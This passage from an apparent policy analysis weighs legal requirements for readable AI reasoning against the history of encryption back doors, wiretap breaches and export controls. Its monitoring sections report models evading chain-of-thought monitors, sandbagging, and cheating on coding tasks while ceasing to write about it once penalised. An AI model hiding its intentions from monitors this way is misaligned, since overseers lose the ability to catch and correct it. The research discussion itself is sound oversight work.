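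The results were more encouraging for difficult reasoning. OpenAI asked both models to solve hidden mathematics problems that Astra could not normally solve without writing, and neither managed it without a monitor detecting it. OpenAI inferred that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning, which supports Korbak and colleagues' original argument. That may be too optimistic, because a model could write down the harmless parts of a harmful plan, such as a timetable or a calculation, and leave out their purpose.

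OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly by its better behaviour. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. However, the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, so a model that wrote less about its intentions might receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Tests of what the models did also favoured Astra, and they are better evidence of its behaviour.

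UK AISI's assessment was narrower than OpenAI's. It found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable, but more compressed than Sol's and with more unclear phrases. It did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor, and it made no claim about how monitorable the model was overall. The institute also found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks, so an inspector with only an ordinary customer's access would have had little to read.

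UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported on 2 December 2026 that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected in May.

### Why a pass mark is hard to set

A legal minimum would also have to allow for chance. Suppose the law requires a standard monitor to catch at least 90% of a model's sabotage, and the regulator tests this by staging 200 cases. If the monitor's true detection rate for a model, meaning the rate it would approach over a very long test, is exactly 90%, the model complies.

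In a single test the monitor will catch about 180 of the 200 cases, but some sets of cases will happen to be easier than others. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within two standard errors, so chance alone can move the score by about 4 points either way. The same model could score 86% on one test and 94% on the next, and it would fall below the legal minimum about 44% of the time.

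A larger test would not solve this by itself, because a model whose true rate exactly meets the requirement will fail nearly half the time however many cases there are. The regulator could instead fail only models that scored below 86%. The compliant model would then fail about 3% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 85% would pass about 39% of the time. With 2,000 cases and a pass mark of 88.5%, the compliant model would fail about 1% of the time and the 85% model would almost never pass.

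The regulator would also need to limit retakes or count every attempt. If the pass mark stayed at 90% with 200 cases, a model with a true rate of 85% would have less than a 3% chance of passing a single test, but about a 23% chance if its developer could take ten fresh tests and submit the best result.

Real tests can have far fewer than 2,000 cases. One of OpenAI's sandbagging tests used 50 programming tasks with three attempts at each. Attempts at the same task tend to be similar, so they provide less information than 150 separate tasks would. If a model rarely cheats, evaluators also have few examples for a monitor to catch, and OpenAI does not report a result from an outcome-property test with fewer than three. Evaluators may then have to tell the model to misbehave, as OpenAI did with Astra.

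The score also depends on the monitor. In OpenAI's December study, larger and more capable models generally made better monitors, and giving a monitor more time to reason improved its results. If a regulator upgraded its monitor, scores could rise even if the monitored models hadn't changed. To compare scores over time, the regulator would have to keep using the old monitor or retest earlier models with the new one.

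### No equivalent of decrypting a message

An inspector can test a key escrow system by encrypting a known message, recovering it with the escrowed key, and comparing the result with the original. If every character matches, the key works. A successful test does not guarantee future access, because a user may later defeat the system, as the Clipper chip showed. But each test has a definite answer because the inspector has the original message.

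An inspector who reads a chain of thought has no separate record of the model's reasoning to check it against. Emmons and colleagues chose not to measure faithfulness because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that people might not understand even the steps a model has to write down, because it could in theory give ordinary words its own meanings, though its training on human language makes this less likely.

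Intervention tests come closest to decrypting a known message, because evaluators plant an influence and know that it changed the answer. However, the tests can check only the influences that evaluators thought to plant. A model's written reasoning could include a planted hint and still omit something else that mattered just as much.

This affects how a legislature could word a requirement. A law could require a monitor to catch nine out of ten staged acts of sabotage, and an inspector could verify that with a large enough test. If the law instead required a model's reasoning to be complete, an inspector might prove a violation by finding something missing, but could never confirm compliance.

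### What changes as developers build stronger models

Preserving readable reasoning requires knowing what damages it. In a study OpenAI published on 10 November, Pachocki and colleagues examined how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it controls the chain of thought it writes, two indirect signs that it will be hard to monitor. Different stages of development affected the two signs differently.

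Better pretraining, which developers measure by lower perplexity, improved models' ability to reason without writing. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

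Pachocki and colleagues call both signs imperfect. A model that can reason silently or control its text may still write an honest account. But the link with perplexity is awkward for regulators, because nearly every developer wants a model that predicts text better. A limit on opaque serial depth would not address this cause. In a LessWrong post on 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the link and asked all the leading developers to publish their own figures. A reporting duty could require these figures, so regulators could see whether a new model was better at silent reasoning than its perplexity would predict.

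The evidence on reinforcement learning changed within a year. In December 2025, OpenAI examined two large training runs and found no meaningful loss of monitorability. The following March, it reported that further training after pretraining lowered a model's control over its reasoning. By September, the opposite had happened with Astra, whose control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, but was still investigating the cause of the increase. A law that approved a training method based on the March evidence could have been out of date by September.

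### Rewarding reasoning that looks clean

One danger is better understood. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It often wrote out its plan in its chain of thought, and a weaker model monitoring that text could catch the cheating. The researchers then tried to improve the model by penalising it during training whenever the monitor found a bad intention in its reasoning.

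At first the penalty made the model cheat less. With more training, it went back to cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor no longer noticed. The model still earned a reward when its cheating succeeded, and it could avoid the penalty by changing what it wrote. Baker and colleagues advised developers not to apply strong training pressure directly to chains of thought, even though this meant leaving some bad intentions in the text.

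The experiment supports the critics' warning that a law rewarding clean-looking reasoning could backfire. An official test should therefore count an incriminating sentence as a success for the monitor instead of failing the model for writing it.

Developers can also apply this pressure by mistake. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have done much harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence largely convincing and estimated that it removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Anthropic has reported a similar accident. A duty to disclose such mistakes would be easier to write than a standard for good reasoning, though regulators would depend on developers to find and report them.

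Training does not always make reasoning less informative. Bakker and Anwar rewarded models for chains of thought that had more "mutual information" with their outputs, so that reading the reasoning leaves less uncertainty about the output. If four outputs are equally likely before someone reads the reasoning and only two are equally likely afterward, the reasoning has supplied one bit of information. No monitor judges whether the reasoning looks good, so training gives the model less incentive to write reasoning that pleases a monitor.

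The extra training improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The cause was compression in one, training against a monitor in another, and training on artificial documents in the third, with methods developed by the researchers themselves or by others. In undamaged models, the extra training also made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses.

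However, a text can predict an action without explaining it. If a model writes "I will delete the file," an overseer learns what it is about to do but not why, though that may be enough to stop it. Developers would need to test the method on their largest models with monitors that were not used in the training. A legislature worried by Baker and colleagues' result could still allow such training by restricting only rewards for how the reasoning looks.

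## What mandated access costs in security and privacy

A legibility requirement might do harm if it gave thieves and spies something new to steal, even if inspectors could measure compliance well. Technologists have made this objection to exceptional access since the 1990s, and several break-ins now support it. The objection applies much more to some legibility requirements than to others.

### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

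After Comey and the British prime minister David Cameron called for access to encrypted messages, fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, many of whom had worked on the 1997 study of key recovery, reconsidered the question in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They concluded that mandated access would do even more damage than it would have in the 1990s, because people now depended on digital networks for far more. They identified three general problems.

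First, engineers would have to remove protections they had recently added, such as forward secrecy, the practice of discarding each key after use. Suppose a service has run for five years and an intruder goes unnoticed for 30 days. With forward secrecy, 30 days of messages are at risk. If the intruder steals an escrow key and also has copies of the old encrypted traffic, five years and 30 days of messages are at risk, about sixty times as much. Modern systems also use the same temporary key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has forged it, so anyone who obtained that key from an escrow agent could write messages that seemed to come from the suspect.

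The second problem is complexity. Any new feature can interact with the rest of a system in ways its designers did not expect, and hundreds of thousands of developers around the world would have to add the access feature. Police would normally use it in secret, which makes it harder to test. Abelson and colleagues report that when the National Security Agency examined telephone switches built to comply with wiretap rules, it found security problems in every switch submitted.

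The third is that access creates concentrated targets. Whoever holds the keys to everyone's data becomes worth attacking. Engineers would normally protect such keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several people, but neither precaution is practical when police want data quickly. The group extended this argument to systems that give authorities readable data directly, without keys. Chinese agents, for example, had broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which of their own people the Americans were watching.

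Officials had not published technical requirements, so the group had to build its own scenarios from speeches by Comey and others. Its paper is therefore better evidence about broad, fast access to messages than about a narrow scheme like the one Carnegie's working group later discussed, in which police must physically hold the phone.

### The Athens wiretaps

The Greek case is the clearest example of outsiders using an interception feature. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstruct it in *The Athens Affair* from parliamentary testimony and company records. Unknown intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and a US embassy employee. The intruders installed their software in early August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics,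 and Vodafone isolated it about seven months later, on 7 March 2005. *Keys under doormats*, however, gives the period as ten months.

The intruders took control of a function that the manufacturer, Ericsson, had built into its switches for lawful wiretaps. Vodafone had not bought Ericsson's interception option, but a 2003 upgrade installed the underlying code anyway. The upgrade did not include the separate management software that would have let staff compare active taps with warrants, so Vodafone lacked the main means of noticing unauthorized taps.

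Intruders this skilled might have found another way to copy calls from a switch they controlled, but the built-in function already provided much of what they needed. Vodafone made the investigation harder by removing the software at once, which probably warned the intruders, and by losing important logs. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote their account in 2007, nobody had found any recordings or established who was responsible.

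### Salt Typhoon

The largest known case involves Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese state, though China denies involvement. According to FBI figures reported in *'Salt Typhoon' Chinese hacking campaign spreads to hundreds of firms* (Nusca, 2025), the campaign began in 2019 and went undiscovered until 2024. The hackers obtained more than a million call records, targeted the calls and texts of more than 100 Americans, including Donald Trump, and operated in over 80 countries. They breached at least nine major American providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen.

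In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that the hackers had also copied information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, later said that the stolen call records and law enforcement directives let the hackers map who was calling whom and learn whom the United States suspected of spying, according to the Daily Herald. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to warn its agents.

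Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026) states that the Salt Typhoon intrusion reached the systems carriers use to comply with wiretap orders, a capability that CALEA requires of them. Opponents of exceptional access often cite the intrusion as proof that access built for the police will let in spies, but the public evidence does not show that the hackers entered through those systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (January 2025) noted that the government had not yet disclosed how the hackers got in. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner wrote that some providers had ignored basic precautions, such as using more than a password to protect their most powerful administrator accounts. The wiretap systems may have made the networks more valuable to spies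 without making them easier to enter.

The government also knew that the networks were weak. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. CISA withheld the report for four years. Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. This is hard to prove, since former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the weaknesses in the report only for early reconnaissance, not to gain entry.

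An FBI official described Salt Typhoon as a continuing broad threat in February 2026, according to CyberScoop (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack* says that the carriers have provided no evidence of removing the intruders, and that regulators have rolled back rules introduced after the attack. The latest congressional investigation, published in August as the Select Committee on the CCP's *Stranger Pings* (2026), found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and network connections in the United States after regulators had denied or revoked their licences. One carrier's network appeared at least 192 times in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers over four days in September 2024, although the committee acknowledged that this did not definitively tie the company to the campaign.

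A separate breach occurred on the government's side, where carriers cannot protect the data they have handed over, however secure their own systems are. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in a system that stores records of whom its surveillance targets call. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that intruders got in through a third party and that the Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident". Nextgov/FCW could not confirm the suspected link to China. The system held no call recordings but did contain personal details about people under investigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026).

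Salt Typhoon also changed the government's advice. In December 2024, CISA told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, the kind that the FBI had spent a decade trying to make readable.

### Weak ciphers that outlived the export rules

A legal restriction can keep causing harm after the government repeals it. American export rules in the 1990s limited the keys that set up a secure web connection to 512 bits. Companies added deliberately weak ciphers so that they could export their products, and other companies supported the same ciphers to keep their own products compatible.

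Much of the software still supported the old export-grade ciphers fifteen years after the government relaxed the rules. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, and in May another team announced a related one called Logjam. Either flaw could let an attacker make a browser and a website use export-grade encryption even though they both supported something much stronger. In early scans, FREAK affected more than a third of websites with trusted security certificates. Logjam affected about 8% of the million most popular secure sites.

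Neither team reported any known victims. Besides the export rules, FREAK depended on programmers' mistakes, and Logjam on a flaw in TLS, the standard that secures web connections. Companies could also have removed the old ciphers sooner, but companies have little reason to spend money removing a feature that seems harmless and that a few old products might still need. If a legislature gives a legibility requirement an expiry date, it should therefore also require companies to dismantle any inspection systems they built to comply.

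### Scanning messages on the user's own device

Some governments and companies have looked for a way to find illegal material without weakening encryption. In client-side scanning, software on a phone checks messages or pictures before the phone encrypts them, and reports only those that match a list or a description. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to scan photos being uploaded to its online storage service for known images of child abuse in this way, but it dropped the plan the following year. European lawmakers have considered a broader version.

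The idea seems to avoid the problem of stolen keys, since there is no spare key and most messages never leave the phone in readable form. Two months after Apple's announcement, fourteen specialists, including many from the 2015 group, rejected this reasoning in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021). They argued that such scanning can fail, that people can evade it, and that governments or others can abuse it. They also denied that running the scan on the user's device is a security feature. The scanner has to read everything to find the few items it reports, and whoever controls the list decides what it looks for. A government could order a company to add political leaflets to a list that began with pictures of abuse, and users might have no way to find out.

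Client-side scanning would expose much less than key escrow if it worked as intended. The worry is how easily someone could extend it, which depends on courts and legislatures as much as on engineering.

### The reply that every system carries risk

Supporters of lawful access answer that these cases are not enough reason to reject it. Hackers also break into banks, hospitals and email providers, and nobody concludes that banks should keep no records. Telephone companies have carried out court-ordered wiretaps for decades, and even Abelson and colleagues described the known abuses as a "small but troubling number".

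Technology companies also guard secrets at least as dangerous as an escrow key. A phone accepts a software update only if the maker has signed it with a secret key, so a thief who had that key and a way to deliver the update could put spyware on millions of phones. In 2018, Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a way to unlock phones for police with a warrant. He reasoned that if Apple can protect its signing keys, it can also protect a key that unlocks phones.

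The weakness in this comparison is that the unlocking key would be used far more often than the signing key. A company signs updates perhaps a few times a month, under conditions it controls. If each of the 17,000 American law enforcement agencies made one request a week, the company would use the unlocking key about 2,400 times a day, on behalf of people it had never met. Signing keys are not perfectly safe either. *Keys under doormats* points out that the malicious programs Stuxnet and Duqu 2 relied on signing keys issued to legitimate companies.

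The reply is right that a risk alone does not rule out mandated access, because a society might accept some extra danger in return for solving more murders. It is most persuasive for rare, slow access to a device that police already hold, and least persuasive for fast access to everyone's messages.

### Readable reasoning breaks no lock

The most serious harm from exceptional access, weaker security, does not carry over to AI reasoning in most cases. A messaging company with end-to-end encryption has to weaken its product before anyone else can read the messages. An AI developer can already read its model's chain of thought, along with the user's question and the answer, so requiring the model to keep reasoning in text gives no one new access. Opaque reasoning also doesn't protect users the way encryption does, because an intruder who reached the developer's servers would normally find the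 question and the answer in plain language.

There are exceptions. Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute service, which runs AI models for iPhone users, so that Apple cannot read the requests and does not keep them. People can also run an open-weight model entirely on their own computers. A duty to store reasoning traces for inspectors would undo Apple's privacy protections. For models run on personal computers, it would require software on the user's machine to keep or report the traces, which comes close to client-side scanning.

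Ordinary monitoring of chains of thought also resembles scanning, because software reads everything and passes a few cases to people. If a monitor checks 100 million conversations a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, someone may have to read 10,000 innocent people's conversations every day. A developer could also use a monitor built to catch sabotage to look for users planning a protest. *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the law on query monitoring is less developed than the technology.

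### What an archive of traces would contain

The larger risks come from keeping the text and sending it to others. A trace can repeat anything the user typed and include material from files, emails and websites an agent opened. It may also contain the model's guesses about the user, for example that someone asking about sleep and alcohol is probably depressed. Tommaso Green and colleagues found in 2025 that models' reasoning often included private details even when the final answer left them out. A company that uses AI to write software or plan a merger would leave trade secrets in its traces.

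Developers may also find dangerous technical detail in a model's chain of thought. Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* explains that because OpenAI avoided training its models to censor their reasoning, that reasoning could contain unsafe material that the answer did not. The less a developer cleans up the chain of thought, the more useful it is to an overseer and the more harm it could do if misused.

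How long a developer keeps the traces matters as much as what is in them. *Keys under doormats* argues that if police want to look back over a year of data, a year of data is at risk. The same applies to traces, and deleting them promptly protects users in much the same way as discarding keys. If a law makes a developer keep traces for a year instead of its usual 30 days, a thief who copies the archive gets about twelve times as much.

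Each extra copy of the archive also adds risk. Suppose any organisation that holds a copy has a 2% chance of losing it to hackers each year. If the developer sends a full copy to a government agency, the chance that at least one copy leaks rises to about 4% (1 − 0.98<sup>2</sup>), assuming the two risks are independent. A central archive for 50 developers would make a leak more damaging, because it would expose all their users at once. If the developers kept separate archives at the same 2% risk, there would be a 64% chance that at least one leaked in a given year, but a typical leak would expose only one developer's users. The central archive might have only a 2% chance of leaking each year, but its size would attract better attackers.

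Those attackers may include AI systems. Pachocki expects agents to be able to break into all but the most secure infrastructure, and thinks there is only a short time to protect critical systems. Now would be a bad time for a legislature to order developers to build large archives.

AI companies have already exposed logs by accident. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Courts can also order companies to keep stored conversations and hand them over. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The duty to keep new logs ended that September, but the court later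 ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Neither case was specifically about chains of thought, but a law that created an archive of traces would create the same risks of accidental exposure and legal demands.

### What traces are worth to a rival

Distillation gives competitors a reason to want the reasoning itself, and they may not need much of it. *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 carefully chosen questions with reasoning traces. With a method for controlling how long it reasoned, the model beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. A service handling a million requests a day would produce 1,000 traces in under a minute and a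 half, though a thief would still have to pick out the good ones.

In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to help create R1. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Anthropic, some requests were designed to obtain step-by-step reasoning. These accusations come from competitors, but they suggest that rivals value reasoning enough to go to considerable trouble for it. They also show that hiding the raw reasoning text gives incomplete protection, since rivals can also learn from answers.

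Distillation is less clearly a harm to the public. Chen and colleagues list it among the benefits of openness, because it produces small, cheap models that can run on a phone and makes people less dependent on a few large companies. It also lets others copy the original developer's expensive work. The public has a stronger interest in preventing it when the copied skills are dangerous and the new model lacks the original's safeguards. A legislature should therefore weigh a developer's lost lead separately from a leak of medical records.

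### How much reasoning developers show

Developers have both hidden and shown their models' reasoning. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 with its reasoning hidden, so customers who built software on the model paid for reasoning tokens they could not see. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed R1's full chain of thought to everyone. Users liked being able to check how the model had reached an answer, and according to Asimov Addendum, this popularity put pressure on Western developers. By March 2025, OpenAI's chat service showed more reasoning than it had at first, though often only a short summary, and Anthropic let customers request Claude 3.7's reasoning. DeepSeek had less to protect than its rivals because R1 was an open-weight model, and anyone who ran it could read its reasoning.

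In September 2026, OpenAI still gave users only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic and Google showed raw reasoning in some settings. According to Pachocki, OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning mainly to protect its ability to monitor its models. When Anthropic first displayed Claude's reasoning in February 2025, it wrote that this would help users trust the answers and help researchers study the model, but warned that people might use the text to get around the model's safeguards.

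For that reason, keeping a model's reasoning from the public may help the overseer, whereas secrecy in encryption protects the user and hinders the overseer. A law that forced developers to show raw reasoning to every customer could therefore damage both security and monitoring.

### The proposal for tiered access

Chen and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2025, with different access for three groups:

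- **Academic users** would receive full raw reasoning. They would have to pass ethical reviews in sensitive fields, remove personal details and promise not to pass the data on.
- **Business users** would buy restricted access under licence. Outside auditors would check compliance, hidden marks would help trace leaks, and violators could pay fines of up to twice their licence fees.
- **General users** would see a short, clear version without jargon or repetition, with a warning not to rely on it for medical, financial or legal decisions.

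The plan correctly treats access as something a law can grant by degrees. Developers would produce the general version after the model had finished reasoning, so they could tidy it without training the model to produce tidy reasoning. But the plan gives its most sensitive material to the largest and least centralised group of institutions. Thousands of universities might qualify, each with its own staff and security, and a promise not to share data would not protect it from hackers. Removing names may not be enough either, since a detailed account of someone's illness and job can still identify them.

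Asimov Addendum suggests dividing access differently. Businesses that use AI for critical work would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough to test their methods, and regulators of high-risk systems would get records they could audit. This matches access more closely to need. A hospital, for example, has good reason to see an AI system's reasoning about its own patients, but not about anyone else's.

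### The security cost of each legibility requirement

The table ranks the five requirements by how much each would increase the risk that private information is stolen or misused. The ranking is a judgement, and the details of a law could change it.

| Requirement | What people outside the developer would see, or what someone would have to keep | Added security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on opaque serial depth | Design details, or only a verified figure | Very low |
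| Reporting duty | Test results, and possibly raw traces from staged tasks | Low |
| Tested minimum | The same, plus test tasks that the regulator must keep secret | Low to moderate |
| Readable mode for high-stakes uses | Fuller traces of real work, if the developer or customer keeps them | Moderate |
| Duty to store traces and give authorities access | A large archive of users' traces, and records of official requests | High |

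This order differs from the earlier ranking by burden on developers. A limit on depth could be expensive for a developer, but it exposes no user's data. Evaluators can invent the tasks for a reporting duty or a tested minimum, so the traces need not contain anything about real people. The main risks of these two requirements are that a tester leaks material useful for distillation, or that developers obtain the secret tasks and train for them.

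A depth limit could also weaken security, because defenders may need very capable models to counter attacks by other AI systems, as Pachocki argues. If a limit made defenders' models noticeably weaker while attackers ignored it, everyone's computers could become less safe even if no archive leaked. Nobody has published a good estimate of this effect.

The telephone cases suggest precautions for a storage duty. Athens is a reason to require that any access system keep a working record of who uses it, and to have outsiders test the system before it goes into service. Salt Typhoon is a reason to guard the list of official requests as carefully as the traces, because the list would reveal whom the authorities were investigating. The FBI breach is a reason to have officials read traces at the developer's offices, as METR's investigators did, instead of taking copies away.

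A narrower law could avoid most of the danger by requiring developers to keep traces from their own internal tests and agents for a long time, but to keep customers' traces past the normal deletion date only after a serious incident. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack studied agents that OpenAI was running on a benchmark, not customers' conversations. But investigators would lose customers' traces if nobody noticed an incident before the normal deletion date. Salt Typhoon went undiscovered for about five years, longer than any ordinary deletion schedule would preserve customers' traces.

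## Can a national rule work across borders?

A country can inspect AI developers within its borders, but people there may still use a model from a country with different rules. Governments have had this problem with encryption for more than thirty years. The United States tried to stop strong encryption from leaving the country and largely gave up in 2000. Britain, Australia and the European Union have since tried to make foreign companies open their services to investigators, with mixed results.

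### The 40-bit limit

For much of the 1990s, the US government regulated encryption exports like weapons exports. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that a software company needed a State Department licence naming the product and the customer before it could sell strong encryption abroad. Approval could take months, and a company that sold through resellers might not know who its customers were. The department could refuse a licence even if the customer could easily buy an equivalent product elsewhere.

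A 1992 agreement let companies export mass-market software under the Commerce Department's lighter rules if the software used one of two approved ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), the State Department checked a product by sending the company test data and a random key. The company encrypted the data with the product, and officials compared the result with the correct answer. That test was more clear-cut than any that exists for a model's reasoning.

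The 40-bit limit pleased neither companies nor intelligence agencies. In 1992 a personal computer could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month, which was too quick for a company protecting its product plans. A 56-bit key would have taken the same computer about 5,500 years. Intelligence agencies had reason to dislike even 40-bit encryption. Their equipment had a fraction of a second to check whether a message was worth recording, and it could not do that if many messages were encrypted.

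The National Research Council concluded that the controls were mainly meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government see and influence what companies were developing. Officials did not expect the controls to stop strong encryption permanently.

The export controls also weakened the encryption that Americans could buy at home, where no law restricted it. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building separate versions was expensive, and selling a stronger one at home would have shown foreign customers that theirs was weaker.

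### Why the government gave way

The government relaxed the rules in stages. In 1996 it moved control of most commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and in 1998 it stopped requiring companies to promise key recovery before they could export 56-bit products. Regulations issued on 14 January 2000 went much further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, they let companies export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. The exceptions were seven countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism.

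Washington had tried to get other countries to keep similar controls. In December 1998 it persuaded the other 32 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and sensitive technology, to cover mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But each member could decide how to apply the agreement. European governments were also learning about ECHELON, a surveillance network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies, and many people suspected that it spied on European companies. In June 2000 the EU ended controls on exports among its members and to close partners. The United States matched the change a month later.

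Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the reversal. Internet commerce needed strong encryption. Open-source software came from loose groups of programmers around the world, so there was often no manufacturer to license. The *Bernstein* case threatened the rules in court. A bill to relax them had passed five House committees, although the Congressional Research Service notes that two approved much more restrictive versions. The government also wanted to buy ordinary commercial products with good security, which companies had little reason to build if they couldn't export them. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules.

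The government had mostly dropped its limit on the strength of exported encryption, but it kept some control. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists what remained: a review before sale, reports after export, and licensing that let officials examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

### What a count of products shows

Opponents of the controls argued that foreigners could get strong encryption without buying it from Americans. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than an earlier survey found in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard. The team at George Washington University searched the web, trade magazines and buyers' guides, and asked for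 suggestions on mailing lists. An industry lobbying group, Americans for Computer Privacy, helped pay for the work.

Hoffman presented the survey to Congress on the day it came out. In the transcript, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, The Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002), Senator John Kerry cited the figures as he explained that he no longer believed the United States could shape the market alone. Barbara McNamara, deputy director of the National Security Agency, replied that foreign products were often less widely used than reports suggested, less secure than their makers advertised and harder to use. A *New York Times* article in the record noted that the survey had no evidence of how many people used the products.

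One case in Hoffman's report is better evidence of lost business than the count. Brokat, a German company, won half of the European market for internet banking software by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. The company had barely existed four years earlier.

In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise during the dispute over the San Bernardino iPhone and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. About 44% of the foreign products were free. Some products could easily change country. Silent Circle had moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland, and after TrueCrypt's anonymous developers abandoned it, programmers in three countries continued their own versions. The researchers treated their total as a minimum and judged quality mainly from marketing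 material.

Schneier and colleagues concluded that any mandatory back door would fail because clever criminals would switch to a foreign product. Levy and Robinson of GCHQ thought habit would make such switching less likely. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, recalls their argument that criminals would not simply change services once they knew that one gave the police access.

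A count of products can't settle this, because a program with ten users gets the same weight as WhatsApp. American wiretap figures are more informative. Officials rarely encountered encryption in 2015, even though hundreds of encryption products were already available. By 2024 they encountered it often, after popular apps had begun encrypting messages by default. This suggests, but does not prove, that most suspects use whatever is on their phones.

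Some criminals do switch. EncroChat, which sold specially modified phones, had about 60,000 users when French and Dutch police broke into its network in 2020. That case suggests a niche product can also be a good target for the police.

Similarly, to judge whether a national rule had failed, a regulator would need to know which AI models people were using for work that could cause serious harm, not just which models had opaque reasoning.

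### Britain's orders to Apple

Apple offers a setting called Advanced Data Protection for iCloud, its online storage service. When a user turns it on, only the user's devices hold the keys to most of the stored data, including backups and photos. Otherwise, Apple holds the keys and can give readable data to the police under a warrant.

In February 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read this data for users anywhere in the world. The order was a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to maintain the means to help investigators. Apple could not legally discuss it. Later that month, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain but kept offering it elsewhere.

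Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" about the demand and ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared it to something you hear about in China. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* cites a *Financial Times* report from that October that the British government had replaced its first notice with one covering only "British users". Nobody outside the case knows whether that means citizens, residents or anyone in the country.

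The Investigatory Powers Tribunal had by then revealed in *Apple Inc -and- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) that Apple was challenging the Home Secretary's powers. The tribunal dismissed the case in October 2025 because circumstances had changed. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own case, announced in August 2026 that Apple had filed another complaint.

On 19 November 2026, three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice (*Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026). They rejected the argument that admitting this would harm national security. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and a hearing on that question is likely in the first half of 2027. The government told reporters that the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep helping investigators as it has for years.

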